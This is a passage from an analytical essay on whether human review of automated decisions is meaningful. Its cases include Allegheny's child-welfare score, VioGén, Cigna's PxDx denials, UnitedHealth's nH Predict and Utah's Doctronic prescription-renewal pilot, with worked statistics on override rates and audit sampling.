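Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing Black and white children with similar scores before and after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that, in their study, the gap in investigations for the highest-risk group fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. It calls the study independent, although Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool. It also summarises an evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford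 researchers, who found that the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose the county used to investigate 80% of Black families with a score of 19 and 60% of white families with the same score, and the tool brings both rates to 75%. The gap between families with the same score disappears. But if Black families are twice as likely to score 19, the county will still investigate a larger share of them overall. The studies also cover different years and versions of the tool.

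In Colorado, when workers couldn't see the score, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with below-average scores. The gap nearly disappeared when workers could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the true effect of showing it could be much smaller. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose by themselves.

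On this evidence, using the score as advice is safer than using it to make decisions. It may help workers treat families with similar histories alike, but it can't show whether those histories reflect greater danger or closer past scrutiny by the agency.

### Objections and replies

The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2021 that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The paper also describes a common criticism that agencies already watch some families too closely and that tools such as Allegheny's build this into their scores. Leaving race out of a model does not solve the problem, because past contact with the agency can carry much of the same information.

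Erin Dalton of the county's DHS concedes that its data are biased, but she told StateScoop that the tools help workers make less biased decisions than they would by instinct. The Colorado results somewhat support her claim, although they are uncertain and come from a county with few Black families.

Another objection concerns poor and disabled parents. Parents who use public benefits or treatment leave records that the model can use, while those who pay for private care may not. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, an online list of coverage, includes Associated Press reports that the tool may flag parents with disabilities and that the Justice Department had scrutinised it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated high-scoring families at similar rates in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This answers the objection only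 in part, because it doesn't show whether poor families are more likely to get a high score.

Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, and most reactions were negative. Participants said the tool made the agency seem more punitive than helpful. Allegheny County DHS replies that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about the child welfare system in general. The second reply is weak, because a parent who distrusts the agency has good reason to object to a tool that helps it choose whom to investigate.

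Some participants wanted the county to give the money to families instead, but the amounts may be small. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, or roughly $60 for each child in the trial. If it prevented even a few serious injuries, it was probably worth more than a single payment of $60 per child.

Participants also wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. Allegheny consulted the community before it introduced the score, but that doesn't help a family dispute its own record. In Colorado, when a county decides not to investigate a report, the family often never learns that someone reported them. They then can't correct a false report, even though it may raise their score the next time someone calls.

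## When human review is only nominal

Supervisors in Allegheny County overruled the software in about four of every ten reports it had marked for investigation. Spanish police overrule a risk score for victims of domestic violence in about one case in twenty. Doctors at an American insurer allegedly signed nearly one denial a second. All three organisations can say a person made the decision, but that means much less at the insurer than in Allegheny County.

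Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change outcomes. A system that formally only advises then makes the decision in practice, as the Court of Justice of the EU recognised for credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

Time is the easiest of the three to check. Suppose a system produces 1,000 decisions a day and five reviewers work eight hours each. Each reviewer has 480 minutes for 200 cases, or 2.4 minutes a case with no breaks. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, the five can read 240 files a day, and they sign the other 760 decisions without having properly read the files. The agency would need 21 reviewers to read all 1,000 files.

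### Job seekers in Poland, women at risk in Spain

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a German internet research institute, notes that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, the clerk had to choose the person's main obstacle to finding work from 22 options. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

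AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. A clerk was present in every case, but her main task was to enter answers into the software. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified what data the system could use. GISWatch describes the challenge as successful.

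In Spain, police ask a woman who reports domestic violence questions and enter her answers in a program, VioGén, which rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. Her protection depends on the rating. Officers might occasionally check discreetly on a woman with a low rating, while one with the highest rating gets an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise a rating by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic one in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave the same figure a decade later in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), so either police practice has hardly changed or people are still repeating the old study.

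Some low scores have been badly wrong. The New York Times reports that 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk.

Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the 95% figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be right, but these numbers don't prove it. If most women who report violence get a low score, many of the deaths will be among them even if the score is fairly accurate. It would be more useful to know whether officers in those 55 cases had information that should have made them raise the score. Eticas also found that only 35% of women knew their score, so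 most could not have asked for a correction. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, keeps a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures it will pay for with each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match the list, software flags it and sends it to a company doctor, who can deny it as medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. The documents show that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time.

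One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previous record of the deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. According to one internal document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would rarely learn of their mistakes through appeals.

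Cigna disputes this account and, in its formal answer to a lawsuit, denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say that doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. They add that PxDx sped up payment of valid claims. Cigna also told ProPublica that it reviews these claims after treatment, so a denial costs the patient money but doesn't prevent care.

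Comparing two codes may take very little time, but the patients suing Cigna allege that it promised physicians would decide what was medically necessary. One second is too little time for a doctor to exercise medical judgement, and a doctor's signature adds nothing to a denial that doesn't require any.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because they could not identify any term in their plans that required Cigna to pay or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) attributes that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30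 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. The scheduling order described in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) sets the trial for November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off coverage. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

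News stories and social media posts often say the tool has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces this figure to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, when only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and we can infer almost nothing about the other 998 denials from those two. People with strong cases are probably also more likely to appeal.

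The newsletter also reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, a reviewer might have had the time and information to disagree with the tool but not the practical authority.

In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith proceed. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but does not settle whether the tool made any. The order also cites a Senate investigation,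 which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth adopted the two together, the finding does not separate their effects. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

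There is better evidence on a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility. In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, on private insurers that provide Medicare coverage. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or their representatives appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. So of every 1,000 denials, the insurers reversed 171, while nobody reconsidered 820. Some reversals may have followed new paperwork rather than a mistake, and the figures do not show which denials involved AI. Still, the insurers' first reviews clearly failed to settle many cases correctly.

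### Green's argument against relying on oversight

A common response to such cases is to require better human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this requirement can make matters worse. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
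3. The condition therefore makes a flawed algorithm easier to approve without making it much safer.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the overseer gets the blame instead of the leaders who chose it and the company that sold it.

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency may be able to avoid the restriction by having a person sign off. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

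The second step depends on experiments and field studies. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in several studies their overrides were harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also sees a problem in the task itself, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

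Green illustrates the third step with a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct for the score's flaws, and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Green argues that the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to justify changing a sentence.

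Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that its staff can oversee it, with evidence from experiments. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

### Do reviewers catch anything?

The second step is the most open to challenge. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many of the scores that a software fault had made too low. The later trial in Colorado found signs that children were safer when workers had a score and were free to ignore it. These workers had other information about each family and time to discuss it or look it up, unlike a reviewer who sees only the software's answer.

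Some of Green's evidence also comes from laboratory tasks with members of the public, who may be worse at reviewing than professionals. It can also be hard to tell whether an override was a mistake. A judge who detains a man whom the software would release may have misjudged his risk, or may know that he has threatened a witness. Such facts wouldn't explain why judges treat Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, unless they were also more common in Black defendants' cases.

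Unreliable review can still do some good. Suppose software makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct 20 of them but also change five correct decisions to wrong ones. The reviewers have removed 15 errors overall, which is worthwhile if the reviews are cheap. If they instead change 40 correct decisions to wrong ones, they add 20 errors overall, and the agency would do better without review. Either result is possible, so the agency has to measure which one it is getting. But Green's third step holds even in the better case, because 185 errors remain, and an official who approved the software because people would review its decisions probably expected far fewer.

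Better design could also help. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making a preliminary decision of their own. He says it is still unclear how much such measures could improve oversight. He adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify an unjust use of an algorithm, such as surveillance that a city should not be doing at all.

### The moral crumple zone

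The fourth step is close to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails. The person then protects the technology's reputation, whereas in the car the technology protects the person. A column in The Observer cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car as examples.

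Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the chief had chosen to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong.

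Nominal review exposes many people to blame for decisions they had little control over. A Cigna denial letter carries a doctor's name, so an angry patient will blame her, even if someone else designed the list, set the pace and decided that she wouldn't see the patient's file. She bears some responsibility because she could refuse to sign. But a more conscientious doctor would change little if she also had about a second for each claim.

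### Laws that require a human

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own circumstances. This gives patients a basis to object if nobody considered their records. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to examine how an insurer's doctors review cases in practice.

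A federal experiment relies on a similar safeguard. Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. It conducted fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million by private Medicare insurers, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In January 2026 Medicare began the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves on care they judge inappropriate. Because the clinicians work for companies that can gain from their refusals, it is especially important to check those refusals independently.

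Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The second use seems to cover a program like VioGén.

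These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 14 addresses reviewers' information and authority better than their time. Even if a developer supplies a clear screen and a working override button, the agency can still give its reviewers only 2.4 minutes a case. Green's objection also applies in part, because being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it.

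### An accurate system or an inattentive reviewer

The easiest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they change the system's recommendations, known as the override rate. A low rate is hard to interpret. Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 cases, and no reviewer changes a correct recommendation:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 20 | 20 |
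| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that reach people | 0 | 180 |

Two agencies can have the same acceptance rate even if reviewers at one catch every error and those at the other miss nine out of ten, because the second agency's software may make more errors. VioGén's 95% acceptance rate and the agreement rates between doctors and software in Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals therefore leave it unclear how many errors reviewers catch. A high override rate isn't necessarily good either, because reviewers may be replacing correct recommendations with wrong ones. If managers set a minimum override rate, reviewers can meet it by changing a few cases at random.

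An agency can test its reviewers by adding made-up cases with wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many they catch, much as researchers did when they gave radiologists false mammogram ratings. If reviewers catch 10 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because even a careless reviewer can notice something like an impossible age. The agency also has to keep the made-up cases from affecting real people.

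An agency can test whether human review is only nominal by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. If they agree with the system in 80% of these cases, but in 98% when they can see its output, the output is changing a lot of their decisions. That might be an improvement if the system is better than the reviewers, so an expert panel should judge the cases in which the two disagree. This test takes more time than ordinary review because reviewers can't rely on the system to summarise the case.

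The third check is to follow what happens after an override. If Spanish officers raise some women's scores from low to high, their superiors could compare those women with others whose scores stayed low. But the comparison can mislead, because a higher score brings a woman more protection. If nobody attacks her, the officer may have been wrong about the danger or may have prevented the attack. Insurers have an easier task, since an outside doctor can review a file without changing what happened to the patient. They could send the doctor a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, which would include the cases of patients who were too ill to object.

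## Medical systems that act without prior approval

Some medical systems openly act without a doctor's signature, whereas Cigna defends its denials by pointing to the doctors who sign them. An insulin pump can change a patient's dose while she sleeps, and a pilot program in Utah is meant to let software renew prescriptions for blood pressure pills. The safety of these systems depends on what they may do alone, how well researchers have tested them and when they hand a case back to a human.

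### Four narrow systems

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Every few minutes, a program predicts the wearer's glucose level and adjusts her insulin, though she still has to enter her meals. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested one such system on 168 people. With automation, people's glucose was in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial. A comparison group with a sensor and a pump but no automation stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. If the sensor stops working, the pump returns to doses set in advance, and the wearer can take over whenever she is awake.

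In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software issues either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to return in a year. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. A specialist examines everyone who tests positive, so a false positive leads to an unnecessary visit, but nobody examines the people who test negative, including the 13% of those with the disease whom the software misses.

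The software may still find more cases than referral to a specialist. In a later randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, all those offered the automated test completed it, while only 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way had an eye examination. At those rates, if 100 patients had the disease, a specialist who missed nothing would find 22 cases, while the software would find about 87.

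In England, some hospitals let a program called DERM discharge patients whom a family doctor has referred urgently for possible skin cancer. Staff photograph the mole through a magnifying lens. If DERM classes the mole as harmless, the patient can go home without a dermatologist looking at the picture. A dermatologist assesses all other cases. In 2025 NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and devices, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. There is little evidence on how well it works on black or brown skin. If DERM misses a melanoma, the patient's main protection is noticing that the mole is changing and going back to the doctor.

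In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, but only radiologists could call a woman back for more tests. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. It sent mammograms that scored 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one.

About 106,000 women took part, and the researchers waited two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

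### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah has allowed much broader action. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state legislature created the office in May 2024. The legislature also let it temporarily adjust how existing rules apply to a particular AI product. In January 2026 the office announced that Doctronic, a health chatbot company, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about prescription renewals.

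The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025, despite its title. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. A patient's request goes through these steps:

1. She opens an account and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name to hers.
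3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries American prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, or passes the case to a doctor.

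The software has to escalate a case if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition is too complex or may involve a complication of the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets an email address for technical support, even though someone with a worn label and two heart tablets left might have more need of a clinician.

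The list has 190 to 192 drugs, depending on the published count. It includes vitamin D, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and contraceptive pills. It also originally included apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm. The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, such as strong opioids.

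### How quickly the doctors step back

The signed agreement has three stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The software moves from advising to acting at the second stage, because renewals start to reach the pharmacy before a doctor has read them.

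Other accounts describe the stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first stage covers 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also counts requests by class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases.

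| Account | Before sending | After sending |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Becker's Hospital Review | First 250 prescriptions in each class | None mentioned |
| Nonalgorithmic | First 250 requests in each group | Next 1,000 requests |
| Fierce Healthcare | All cases in the first stage | 10% of cases, then random samples |

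The agreement is the best guide to what Doctronic must do, but the office's director can approve changes in writing, so practice may now differ from it. The drug list has at least nine classes, so requiring 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the software could act alone across the whole list. The first stage lasted months. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press in July that doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

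Staged release means reducing human checking in steps, each conditional on results from the step before. The Doctronic agreement only partly meets this definition, because it lists what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the software must reach before the next stage. Instead, the number of patients determines when checking is reduced. If doctors had rejected a third of the first 250 renewals, no clause would have automatically kept the software in the first stage. The office could still have stepped in, since it can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

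### Results from the first months

Utah published five months of results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as the need for a new blood test. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and otherwise wanted more information. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. Doctors judged 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

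Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor had doubts, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Both had doubts | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Overcautious | 87 |

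The 97% figure is biased upward because second doctors could clear renewals that the first doctors had questioned, but did not check the 655 that the first doctors had accepted. If they had reviewed those too and questioned 9% of them, another 59 renewals would have been disputed.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that as of spring 2026 there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, reports that ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it. According to a State of Utah presentation, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That suggests the AI's judgement is not unusual, but doctors who all tend to renew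 prescriptions too readily would produce the same result.

Doctronic's founders have also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study is weak evidence about renewals, because the founders co-wrote it and because treating a new sore throat is a different problem from renewing a heart drug that someone has taken for six years.

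More recent figures suggest that the AI did little by itself. On 22 October 2026 KUER, Utah's public radio station, published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of KUER's report, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That seems to conflict with the 72% in the earlier data, but the two figures probably count different things. For example, the earlier one may leave out people who gave up before the AI reached a recommendation. Either way, not all of the 2,317 requests tested the AI's decisions.

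In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. This roughly fits the 97% that the company reports if doctors reviewed about 430 renewals, since 13 is 3% of 430.

### What 250 safe cases can show

At about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its web page on the pilot. Suppose the first 250 patients all come through without serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in a small group. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians look for the rate *p* at which 250 patients in a row would escape harm only 5% of the time:

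(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

If none of 250 cases involves serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious harm is about 1.2%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of cases. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would seriously harm 120 people. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, Doctronic would need about 3,000 patients with no serious harm.

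The limit also applies only to the mix of patients that the doctors reviewed. With 250 patients and 190 drugs, each drug would average little more than one patient. If the patients were spread evenly over nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and no harm among 28 people is compatible with a harm rate of about 10%. This is a good reason to review 250 cases in each class, as some accounts describe, rather than 250 patients in total, as in the signed agreement.

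Counting harm in the first stage has a further problem. A doctor authorised every renewal and would probably have stopped any dangerous one the AI recommended, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. To learn how the AI would do alone, the state has to look at the recommendations that doctors rejected. The office's web page reports that these disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but that finding comes from an analysis Doctronic supplied.

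Agreement rates are uncertain too. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate is probably between 89% and 98%. At those rates, a doctor would disagree with the AI on between 200 and 1,100 of every 10,000 renewals.

### What a 10% audit can miss

In the last stage, doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI sends out seven bad prescriptions in a month and doctors audit a random 10% of renewals. Each bad prescription has a 90% chance of being left out of the audit, so doctors have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of missing all seven and about a 52% chance of catching at least one. If they check only 5% of renewals, which the agreement allows, the chance of catching at least one falls to 30%.

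A doctor also has to recognise a bad prescription when she reads it. If she notices only half of them, a 10% audit is as effective as a 5% audit by a doctor who notices them all, and the chance of finding one is again 30%. There would have to be about 29 bad prescriptions for a 10% audit to have a 95% chance of including at least one, whether or not she noticed it.

A monthly audit can come too late for the patient, who could have taken most of a 30-day supply before a doctor reviews her case. The audit can still protect later patients if the company traces one bad prescription to a fault that affects many, such as a missed drug interaction.

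A company could get more from the same number of reviews by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewals in a month are for blood thinners and doctors have time to read 100. They could read all 50 and a random 50 of the other 950. They would see every bad renewal of a blood thinner, but only about 5% of the other bad renewals. This is probably worthwhile when the drugs range in risk from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner.

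### Agreement is not a patient outcome

An agreement rate measures whether a doctor would have made the same decision, not whether the decision was good for the patient. Suppose a woman's kidney function has declined since her last blood test, but she tells the AI that she feels fine. The AI renews her drug, and the reviewing doctor agrees because nothing in front of him suggests a problem. The pilot records an agreement, and she keeps taking too high a dose. In the five-month data, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed the same things.

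Disagreement can also be harmless. A doctor who wants a blood test before renewing a cholesterol drug may be more careful than necessary, and a patient who goes without the drug for three weeks while waiting for an appointment may be worse off. Doctronic's case for the pilot depends on patients in that position. Utah's policy office cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Software that helped with even a small part of that could do a lot of good.

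Nobody has shown that Doctronic's prescription renewals benefit patients. On its web page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures would come in later stages. The state could compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way, and count the days without medicine, emergency visits and hospital admissions in each group. The comparison would be more reliable if the state assigned early access at random, since people who choose an online chatbot may be younger or healthier than those who don't. MASAI was informative because it randomly assigned women to two groups and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings.

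### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 (March in some reports), the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The 11 members who signed argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared, and a drug that once worked may no longer be the best choice. Without this reassessment, they wrote, patients can spend months or years on outdated treatment.

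The state declined to halt the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision in the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The response added that the office could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board's role was advisory. Officials also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began, but KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) notes that they did not say what these experts concluded overall.

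The state's reply was a reasonable defence of the first stage, when the software could only advise. But the board objected to automated renewal, which begins when prescriptions no longer need review before they are renewed. However, the board described how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, which is not always how they do it. As the office later pointed out, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little attention to each patient. If that is usual practice, software that asks every patient about side effects might do better.

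### Medical records and liability

Critics also objected that Doctronic might not have access to a patient's medical record. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary quoted by Nonalgorithmic, four researchers wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has supplied, but not the patient's kidney function or a hospital doctor's note that the patient should stop taking one of them.

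In its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical record or arrange a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these, or leave the pilot unchanged. It recommended the second option. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to recommend that she share her record or book the free appointment, and ask why if she declined. The office worried that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may need the service most.

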